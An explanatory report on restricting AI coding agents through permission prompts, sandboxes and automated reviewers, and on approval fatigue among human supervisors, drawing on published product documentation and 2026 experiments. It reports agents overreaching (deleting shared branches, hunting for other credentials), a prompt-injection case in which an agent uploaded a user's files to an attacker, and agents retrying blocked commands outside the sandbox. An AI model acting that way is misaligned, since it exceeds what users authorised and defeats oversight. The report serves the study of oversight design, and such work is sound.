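# The productivity cost of restricting AI agents, and approval fatigue in the people who supervise them

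## How coding agents are restricted and what the restrictions can cost

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A person types a request in ordinary language. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this loop repeats until the work is finished or something stops it. The agent reads and edits a project's files, runs shell commands (typed instructions that start tests, move files and operate other programs), installs packages of other people's code and contacts machines on the internet.

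An unrestricted agent on a developer's own machine can do almost anything the developer can, so the makers of these agents restrict them. The restrictions take up time and attention, and sometimes leave work unfinished. Much of the public evidence about how well the restrictions protect people, and how much they get in the way, comes from the companies that sell the agents. Their documentation is good evidence of what a setting does, but they have a commercial interest in saying that it protects people well and bothers them little.

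### The restrictions

The simplest restriction is the permission prompt, which appears while the agent works and requires a person to allow or refuse one action. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code had few other restrictions at launch. It read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. An allow rule is a setting that lets a class of actions, such as every run of a project's test command, go ahead without a prompt. In OpenAI's Codex, users can write rules that allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt, depending on the words it begins with.

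A sandbox limits the files, processes and network addresses an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits while a command runs, so, as Anthropic points out, they hold whatever command the model chose. (In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands; the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead.) A sandbox often comes with a network allowlist, a list of the only internet addresses the agent may contact. OpenAI runs Codex inside the company under a policy of this kind, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

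An automated reviewer is a model that judges an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Claude Code uses one in auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default for interactive sessions. Codex has an optional one that reviews only actions that would otherwise trigger a permission prompt, such as leaving the sandbox.

Bypass mode removes all or nearly all of these restrictions, and the agent acts without permission prompts. Users also call it skip-permissions or YOLO mode. Codex's version, which has the short name `--yolo`, turns off the sandbox as well as the prompts. Claude Code keeps a few checks even in this mode. By default, it still stops before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's whole home directory.

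These restrictions are common across the industry. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. It found permission prompts in 15, configured limits on what the agent can access in 16, and written policies in 14. None had an automated check of whether an action fits the user's intent, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both ship an automated reviewer that does this.

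### The harms they are meant to prevent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions by their cause. One cause is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming a database is a test copy when other people are using it.

Agents can also overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for or authorised. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal log of such incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other credentials that might work. Overreach is hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

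The third cause is prompt injection, in which a web page, a file or the output of a tool contains hostile instructions that the model may follow. Outside researchers reported a case to Anthropic involving Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The sandbox was working as designed, but it did not block the upload because the files went through Anthropic's own internet address, which the product needs and which was therefore on the network allowlist.

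Anthropic names a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own. When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

### A library upgrade under four regimes

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade a library (a package of outside code that the project depends on), run the tests and push the branch. A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the system that records the project's history, and pushing it copies it to a server where colleagues can see it. The agent has to read the manifest (the file that lists the project's packages and their versions), change the version number there, run a command that downloads the package from a public registry, and run the tests. If the new version breaks something, the agent repairs the code and runs the tests again. It then commits the change, which records it in Git, and pushes the branch.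 This example applies the two companies' published rules to a hypothetical task, and nobody has timed it.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent reads the manifest without asking, then stops for approval seven times: at the edit to the manifest, the download, the first test run, the repair, the second test run, the commit and the push. An allow rule for the test command would remove two of these prompts. The agent can take any action the developer approves, but if the developer leaves after typing the request, it waits at the first edit, a one-line change, until they return. Larger jobs produce more prompts, and Wang and colleagues write that a single restructuring task can trigger dozens.

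**A sandbox with no network.** Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it has no network access. It can therefore edit the manifest but can't download the new version from the registry. By default, Codex asks the developer for permission to run the download outside the sandbox, and continues if the developer agrees. If the developer has turned prompts off but kept the sandbox, Codex does what it can within those limits. Unless the new version is already on the machine, Codex can't run the tests against it and may produce a repair that looks reasonable but is untested. It also can't commit, because the folder where Git stores its history is read-only, or push, because that needs the network. The developer gets some edited files and has to finish the job by hand.

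The cloud version of Codex installs the packages the developer has specified while the network is open, then closes the network by default before the agent starts. The agent can therefore use an upgrade the developer prepared in advance, but with the network closed it can't download a different version that it chooses while working.

An allowlist lets the agent complete more of the task. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, the npm package installer and Git over HTTPS can connect to hosts the user has allowed, but plain SSH, another common way to push code, and most database drivers still cannot. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier edition of the documentation, lists Docker, a tool for running software in containers, as incompatible with the sandbox, so a test suite that starts its database in Docker fails there. Claude Code may then retry the failed command outside the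 sandbox. The user decides whether to allow the retry in Manual mode, the automated reviewer decides in auto mode, and the retry runs without review in bypass mode. A strict setting turns these retries off.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, except for edits inside the project, which need no review. By default, the reviewer lets the agent install packages that the manifest declares and push to the repository it is working in, so an ordinary dependency upgrade should run without stopping. If a colleague has meanwhile pushed to the same branch, the server may reject the agent's push. If the agent then tries a force push, which would overwrite the colleague's work, the reviewer blocks it by default and gives a reason. The agent can then look for another way, such as merging the colleague's changes first. A developer who wants the force push has to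 name the branch, because "you can force-push" is not enough. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

In bypass mode, every step runs, including the force push if the agent chooses it. Any code that the new package executes during installation has the developer's own access to the machine. If nothing goes wrong, the result is the same branch that auto mode would have delivered, perhaps slightly sooner, because each review in auto mode adds a round trip to a server. A developer may work for a long time before a session does go wrong. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access.

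In the same task, the restrictions protect against different problems. If the new library's release notes contain a hidden instruction to upload the project's passwords, a closed network stops the upload even when a tired developer approves the command. Adding GitHub to the allowlist so that the push can succeed weakens this protection, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data out. A sandbox does little to prevent a bad edit inside the project folder, which a person reading the prompt might have caught.

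### Three kinds of cost

The most visible loss is time spent waiting, because the agent sits idle from when a prompt appears until someone answers it. Seven prompts answered in ten seconds each delay the upgrade by 70 seconds, while a single prompt that appears as the developer walks into an hour-long meeting delays it by an hour. The delay therefore depends at least as much on whether the developer is there to answer as on the number of prompts.

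Restrictions also take up the developer's attention. For each prompt, a developer stops other work, reads a command, judges it and tries to return to what they were doing. A log of response times records little of this. A prompt answered in two seconds may have interrupted half an hour of concentration, or the developer may not have read it at all. Sandboxes require attention too, mostly in advance. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

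Some restrictions stop the agent from doing a task at all, such as running a test suite that needs Docker, pushing over SSH, or downloading from a registry that isn't on the allowlist. An automated reviewer adds to the disruption through false blocks, in which a reviewer or rule refuses a safe action. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to one retry, since the agent tends to find another path. That is plausible for a coding session with several ways to reach the same goal, but less plausible when the blocked action was the task itself.

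Designers can trade these costs against each other, so any single measure of them is unreliable. A sandbox with no network and no prompts causes no waiting or interruptions, but it leaves the library upgrade unfinished. Someone who counted only prompts would see a pure gain. Anthropic says constant approval leads to inattention, slower work, and an agent that works less efficiently while it waits. It makes this claim on a page that recommends the sandbox as the remedy, though it also acknowledges there that some tools do not run inside the sandbox.

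### Approval rate, catch rate and erosion

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they approve without checking, because the approval rate covers both safe and dangerous actions. The catch rate is a separate measure, the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer, human or automated, refuses.

When most requests are safe, careful and careless reviewers both have high approval rates. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 permission prompts, five of them for dangerous actions, and refuses 70. The approval rate is 93% whether the developer caught all five dangerous requests or none of them. A reviewer who refused only those five would have an approval rate of 99.5%.

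To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Human review caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89%, which, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, still lets 11% through. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose. Catch rates also depend on which dangers are tested. Anthropic had earlier reported that the automated reviewer caught 83% of 52 cases of overreach drawn from its employees' real sessions.

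The low human figure raises the question of erosion, which is whether a restriction causes behaviour that removes its own protection. Anthropic has asked this about Claude Code's permission prompts. It writes that approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention to prompts as they answer more of them, appeared within weeks of the product's launch, so that a feature meant to provide oversight "could arguably have the opposite effect". In that case, the prompts would keep appearing while the catch rate fell.

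People can also loosen restrictions by changing the settings. Wang and colleagues argue that clicking "always allow" only ever widens what an agent may do, because no product offers a principled way to narrow it again. In Claude Code, an allow rule for a command also approves retrying that command outside the sandbox, so a rule meant only to save clicks can also let the command escape the sandbox. Bypass mode loosens restrictions the furthest. An administrator can prevent much of this loosening by locking the strict sandbox setting, although a developer can usually still run the blocked command by hand.

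A high approval rate does not show that prompts erode oversight. Nor does a low catch rate, because people may have been inattentive from the first prompt. Showing erosion in the strict sense requires evidence either that the catch rate falls as prompts accumulate or that prompts lead people to loosen settings they would otherwise have left alone. Some loosening is sensible. A developer who has approved the same test command forty times learns almost nothing from the forty-first prompt, and an allow rule for that one command removes very little oversight.

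## What attention research and simple arithmetic predict

Psychologists and security researchers studied inattention to warnings long before coding agents existed. Their work suggests that a person might approve a dangerous command because they have seen too many prompts, because too few of the prompts are dangerous, or because the agent has been right so often that checking it seems pointless. These causes can act together, but they need different remedies, and only the first produces approval fatigue in the strict sense.

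### Habituation, rarity and complacency

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Thompson and Spencer (1966), in *Habituation*, listed its standard characteristics, drawing largely on experiments with animal reflexes. The response weakens faster when the stimulus comes more often, it recovers after a break, and the weakening spreads to similar stimuli. If people respond to permission prompts the same way, a developer who has approved forty harmless commands will read the forty-first less carefully, then read somewhat more carefully again the next morning. They may also skim an unfamiliar prompt about deleting a database because it appears in the same box as the prompts about running tests.

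The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, and found that they did surprisingly badly when the tool seldom appeared. Expertise does not remove the problem. In an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, participants missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common.

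People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

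Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner. They therefore miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Applied to permission prompts, this means that when dangerous requests are rare, people would approve a larger share of all requests and catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones, even if they weren't tired of prompts.

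The numbers from luggage screening probably do not apply to approving agents' commands, because a dangerous command can look ordinary even to someone who reads every word, while a knife in a luggage image is visible to anyone who looks directly at it.

Automation complacency is a loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people a flight-simulation task in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. After about twenty minutes, people whose automation had been steadily reliable caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied between good and bad. When watching the engine was their only task, people did it well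 however reliable the automation was. A developer supervising a coding agent usually works under both of the conditions that led people to miss failures, because the agent is mostly right and the developer is often doing something else while it runs.

### What people did with earlier prompts and warnings

Android phones in 2011 listed the resources an app wanted, such as the camera or the contact list, on the last screen before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied this screen in *Android Permissions*. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. They then watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. They excluded one person who had never installed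 an app unaided. Of the other 24, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 did not look but knew the screen listed them, and 10 did not know the permissions were there.

Three of the ten who knew about the permissions said they used to read them but had stopped. One said she had worried about apps that asked for her location until so many asked that she stopped being concerned. Felt and colleagues suggest this was warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps displayed such a request. These three people's attention eroded in the strict sense, but more than three times as many people had never noticed the list and so had no attention to lose. The ratio is only suggestive, because the sample is tiny and the remarks were unprompted.

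Paying attention to permissions did not guarantee understanding them either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Those who said they looked at permissions averaged 30% correct answers, compared with 19% for the rest. A developer should understand a shell command better than a phone owner understands "read phone state and identity", but can still read a prompt and misjudge it.

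Habits formed on one kind of dialog can carry over to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They took response time and use of the online help as signs of whether a person had thought about the answer. Polite requests and buttons stressing that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to the licence screens that people must accept before they can use a program.

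If that explanation is right, developers may already be in the habit of accepting prompts when they see an agent's first permission prompt. A low catch rate on early prompts would then reflect habituation from other software.

Browser warnings are the main evidence on the other side, because people heeded most of them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports on 25.4 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing. Browsers show a malware or phishing warning when a site is on a list of known dangerous sites, and an SSL warning when they can't verify that they have reached the genuine site. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page.

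| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Felt worked at Google, and Akhawe did the Firefox work as an intern at Mozilla, so both companies helped measure their own browsers' warnings. Google's browser had the worst result, so bias toward their own products is unlikely to explain the findings. The data came only from people who had agreed to share usage statistics, and the Firefox SSL figure is based on about 11,000 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions.

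Accuracy is probably the most important difference between these warnings and the prompts people ignore. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was correct. Many SSL warnings came from harmless server configuration mistakes, so people were often right to click through them.

The warnings were also infrequent. Akhawe and Felt's totals come to about three malware warnings per affected copy of Chrome over roughly five weeks, whereas Wang and colleagues describe dozens of prompts from one coding task. Each Chrome warning filled the page and advised the user to leave. Users usually lose little by leaving when another website will do, but refusing an agent's command holds up work the developer has just asked for.

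Chrome's SSL warning stopped a much smaller share of people than Firefox's. Getting past the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks mattered much. In Firefox, 84% of the people who made the first two clicks also made the third, and Chrome's two-click malware warning stopped fewer people than Firefox's one-click version. Firefox's SSL warning looked sterner, with a picture of a policeman, which probably helped. Chrome also let nobody through on certain important sites, such as Google and PayPal. Its rate excluded those cases, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

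Another possible cause was that Firefox by default remembered a site the user had accepted, while Chrome asked again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a user gets warnings for two sites, leaves one, and visits the other nine times. Her click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, although her choices are the same. Approval rates for coding agents have the same weakness. A developer with an allow rule for the test command never sees the prompts that would have been easiest to approve, so their approval rate will be lower than that of a colleague without the rule, even if the two judge every action alike.

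The study does contain signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through warnings for expired certificates, which were much less common, 57.4% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt call this consistent with warning fatigue, but the data don't show that fatigue was the cause. People may have learned, correctly, that the common error was usually harmless.

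Developers may be more likely than the average browser user to click through warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, and Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to take the risk. But Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings more often than Linux users did.

These field rates also contradict a paper on agents by Wang and colleagues, which says that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies of older browsers found rates that high. But in one later laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments that pay people to supervise a coding agent may have the same problem.

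### The human time behind one caught action

Let t be the time a person spends reviewing one permission prompt, d the share of prompts that are dangerous, and c the catch rate. Reviewing N prompts takes N × t. Those prompts contain N × d dangerous requests, and the person refuses N × d × c of them. Dividing the time by the number of catches removes N:

time per dangerous action caught = t / (d × c)

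In one controlled experiment the review time t was 16.3 seconds, and Anthropic's paid testers had a catch rate c of 13.6%. If a reviewer matches both figures and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, they spend 16.3 / (0.001 × 0.136) seconds, or about 33 hours, reviewing for each dangerous action they catch. In that time they answer about 7,350 prompts and approve about six other dangerous actions.

d is an assumption, and the time per catch is inversely proportional to it. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, catching one takes 3.3 hours of review, and if one in 10,000 is, it takes 333 hours. t and c come from different studies with different people and tasks, so perhaps no reviewers have both spent 16.3 seconds per prompt and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The formula also leaves out the time an agent waits for an answer and the time a developer needs to get back to other work.

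Suppose a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, the reduction Anthropic reports for its own sandbox, and that all the removed prompts were safe. Of each 1,000 prompts, 160 remain, including the dangerous one, and the time per catch falls to 5.3 hours. The person still approves 86.4% of the dangerous requests, so the only gain so far is in time.

A sandbox that removed prompts at random would do much worse. Of the remaining prompts, 1 in 1,000 would still be dangerous and each catch would still take 33 hours of reviewing, but 84% of dangerous actions would run without a prompt. The person would stop about 2% of all dangerous actions, down from 13.6%.

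The formula treats t, d and c as independent, but the attention research suggests they may not be. Anthropic's testers each met one dangerous command in a session, which is probably more often than the assumed one prompt in 1,000. The prevalence effect suggests that their catch rate would be lower if dangerous commands were that rare, so 33 hours may be too low. On the other hand, the testers had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless and lowered the catch rate they achieved. The prevalence effect also implies that removing safe prompts might raise the catch rate as well as save time. If the rate doubled to 27.2%, catching one dangerous command would take 2.7 hours.

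Minimizing the time spent per catch is not a sensible goal on its own. Someone who glanced at each prompt for two seconds would need only four hours per catch if they caught as much as before, but they would probably miss more. Whether 33 hours per catch is too long also depends on what the person saves. It is reasonable for a company's production database but absurd for a branch that a colleague can restore in a minute.

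### A simulated approver who tires

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) models a person whose chance of making a mistake depends on the number of prompts. The simulated person works through a session of ten tasks, and each prompt makes the next approval more likely, whether or not the action is safe. The tasks and attacks come from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents that face prompt injection. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill work at the company Sports Vision AI and were testing an approval system they had built.

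Under the central fatigue setting, attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that the narrower policy allowed without a prompt, and the other 6 came from attacks that the simulated person had a chance to refuse. The narrower policy nearly solved the fatigue problem, but attacks through the actions it no longer asked about offset most of that benefit.

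Kodathala and colleagues conclude that fewer prompts help only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter. Their simulation's fatigue parameters are assumed without human data, and changing them changes which policy performs best, so the four-point advantage over asking about everything is weak evidence. The conclusion hardly depends on the simulation, though, because the formula above gives the same answer when a filter removes dangerous prompts along with safe ones.

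Another of their simulations is relevant to allow rules. In one scripted attack, the agent tried to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. Offering an "allow similar" option cut the attack's success from 20% to zero against a simulated approver who read the main details, because the option never extended to new recipients. It raised success from 30% to 70% against one who sometimes approved without reading, because a single careless approval then covered later actions too. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but it is plausible that the safety of a standing permission depends on how carefully the person read the request before granting it.

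### Predictions

The theories predict different patterns, and evidence from coding agents can tell some of them apart.

- If prompts cause habituation, the same person's catch rate should fall and their answers should get faster as prompts accumulate, with some recovery after a break. Testing this requires dangerous requests at different points in a person's experience, since a single average can't show a decline.
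- If rarity is the problem, removing safe prompts should raise the catch rate, even among people who have already answered thousands. People should also refuse fewer safe actions when danger is rare.
- If complacency is the problem, people who do other work while the agent runs should catch less than people who only watch it. More reliable agents should get less scrutiny, and a person who backs up a good automated reviewer should become a worse check on it.
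- If people bring the habit of accepting from other software, the catch rate should be low at the first prompt and stay roughly level.
- Removing safe prompts should lower the approval rate even if nobody reads more carefully. For a developer who refuses 70 of 1,000 prompts, removing 840 that they would have approved leaves the same 70 refusals out of 160, and the approval rate drops from 93% to 56%.

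## Controlled experiments on whether people refuse dangerous requests

Three experiments from 2026 planted dangerous or unauthorised requests among ordinary ones and measured the share of them that people refused. It ranged from 13.6% among people busy with a coding task to 75.8% among volunteers whose only task was to judge requests, half of them malicious.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

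Anthropic recruited its 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. It is unclear how much they knew about shell commands, because Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, while a chart caption that Willison reproduces calls them paid developers.

Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, so each command has both a human and an automated decision.

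The testers refused 143 commands and the automated reviewer refused 937. The reviewer refused 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed, which leaves 137 that both refused.

| | Automated reviewer refused | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

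If a refusal from either the person or the automated reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The automated reviewer alone caught 89.0%. Adding a person would therefore have raised that by about half a percentage point, and the person would have had to answer every prompt in every session.

People were also worse at catching the commands that the automated reviewer missed. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands it stopped but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it let through. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. Apparently, the commands the reviewer failed to stop also tended to look harmless to people. However, six is a small count, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If most of the 116 came from one or two commands, the pattern may be specific to those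 commands.

The table is also relevant to systems in which a person can overrule the automated reviewer's refusals. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the reviewer refused, or 85%. People would presumably look harder at a command that came with a warning, which this experiment didn't test. But Claude Code hands decisions back to the user after repeated blocks, and a user who answered as these testers did would undo most of the protection.

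Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This drop among testers is the closest thing to direct evidence of approval fatigue in people using a coding agent. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command, or how many testers were in each group. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been answering quickly from the start.

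Even if fatigue caused the whole decline from the early catch rate, it accounts for only a small part of the misses. If every tester had kept up the early rate, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. Most of the inattention was already present near the beginning, perhaps because testers were used to accepting prompts in other software, or because they saw nothing worth protecting in a borrowed environment. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small experiment on consent prompts for agents, gives a little support to the first explanation. It screened its 16 participants beforehand and found only 3 who read prompts carefully.

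With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. Developers may behave differently on their own code, where they have more to lose but may also be in more of a hurry, and this is a larger source of doubt than sampling error.

Anthropic, which had a product change to support, does not list the commands. Its reviewer targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and commands chosen for being clearly dangerous are likely to fit that description. The choice of commands therefore probably raises the 89% figure more than it lowers the 13.6% figure.

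Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so it's unclear how much of the 13.6% reflects attention rather than luck. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored the same.

### Approving each action, or writing rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are better protected if they decide in advance what an agent may do. The study had no company or institutional funding. Participants were US residents outside the software industry, who earned $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 remained after Yan applied exclusion criteria set beforehand.

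Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed to carry out the user's requests and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages, or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The simulation involved no real accounts.

One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. Another 44 had an automated reviewer, which let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the person, including all 7 cases of overreach. The reviewer refused nothing on its own, so this group's catch rate also measures people's decisions. Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and private information. Five actions fell outside these four categories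 and ran without a prompt.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment for the action and the order of presentation, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Yan initially assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited extra people for the rules group only. Among the people recruited before that change, the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was 25.0 points, although only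 16 of them were in the rules group.

The rules protected so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to a prompt. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. "Never" rules stopped another 31 cases. The day contained no legitimate reason to read private data, so a "never" rule there would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any legitimate work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known that no legitimate need would come up when they wrote the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

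People with rules were also more lenient at the prompts they did see, which is harder to explain. They approved 66.8% of overreach requests, compared with 40.3% in the group prompted for every action and 46.1% in the automated-review group, and their approval rate was the highest for each of the seven actions. Selection explains some of this, because anyone who had written a "never" rule for an action didn't see the prompt and so couldn't refuse it. But it can't explain all of it, because the group's overall blocking rate was the lowest even with those rules counted. Perhaps people felt that their rules already protected them. Yan's data can't show whether they did, and participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

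Approving overreach was not always a mistake. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. The group blocked 67.6% of the other overreaching actions. Some approvals, however, went against what people had said they wanted. Before the task, everyone answered questions about similar actions. The rules group later saw prompts for 56 cases of overreach where they had answered "never" about a similar action, and they approved 24 of them.

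Writing rules cut the number of prompts by 39% but the average time by only about 9%. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, but the interval runs from a saving of 46.3 seconds to a loss of 20.6 seconds, so writing rules may not have saved any time.

In Yan's study, the 35 people with rules spent 3,414.6 seconds in total answering prompts, or 97.6 seconds each, which leaves about 31 seconds each for writing the rules. They would not have to spend those 31 seconds again if they used the same rules on a second day, and Yan expects the savings to add up over longer use.

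The prompts left after filtering also took longer to answer. People who saw every prompt spent about 7.9 seconds on each, people with rules about 9.0, and people with the automated reviewer 12.0. A filter removes the prompts that were quickest to answer, so multiplying the number of removed prompts by the old average time overstates the time saved. The same is probably true of sandboxes and allow rules for coding agents.

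The participants came from outside the software industry and judged everyday actions, not shell commands. The session was short, and no participant stood to lose money or data. The catch rates are therefore weak evidence about developers. The preference for "ask" may apply to developers better, because a developer who writes a broad rule for future commands faces the same uncertainty about what it will cover.

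### What the approval screen shows

Some requests are dangerous only because of what the agent has already done. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a report file. Several steps later, it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next action gives the user no reason to refuse.

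Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on both requests of this kind and simpler ones. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice trials, every participant judged 12 requests, six of them malicious.

The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done, in order. The last, the team's own design, contained the same facts as the full log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, with links to the steps that supported it. For example, it might state that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It did not tell the participant whether the action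 broke the rules.

| Screen | Dangerous requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Dangerous approvals were 31 points lower with the best screen than with the plainest one, but decisions took twice as long, and scores on a standard workload questionnaire (higher means more demanding) were more than 50% higher. With 20 people per screen, the exact size of the fall in dangerous approvals is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to produce one so large.

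Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising them is much less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their own screen cut dangerous approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log, with an interval from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Participants also seemed to understand the requests better and to approve slightly fewer safe ones, but the intervals for both differences included zero. The screen saved 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 that barely excludes zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests whichever screen they used.

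Showing people more detail helps only in some forms. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in the usual list of an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues report that one redesigned display in that work helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence. Hossain and colleagues' own screen seems to have avoided that problem, since participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did with the full log.

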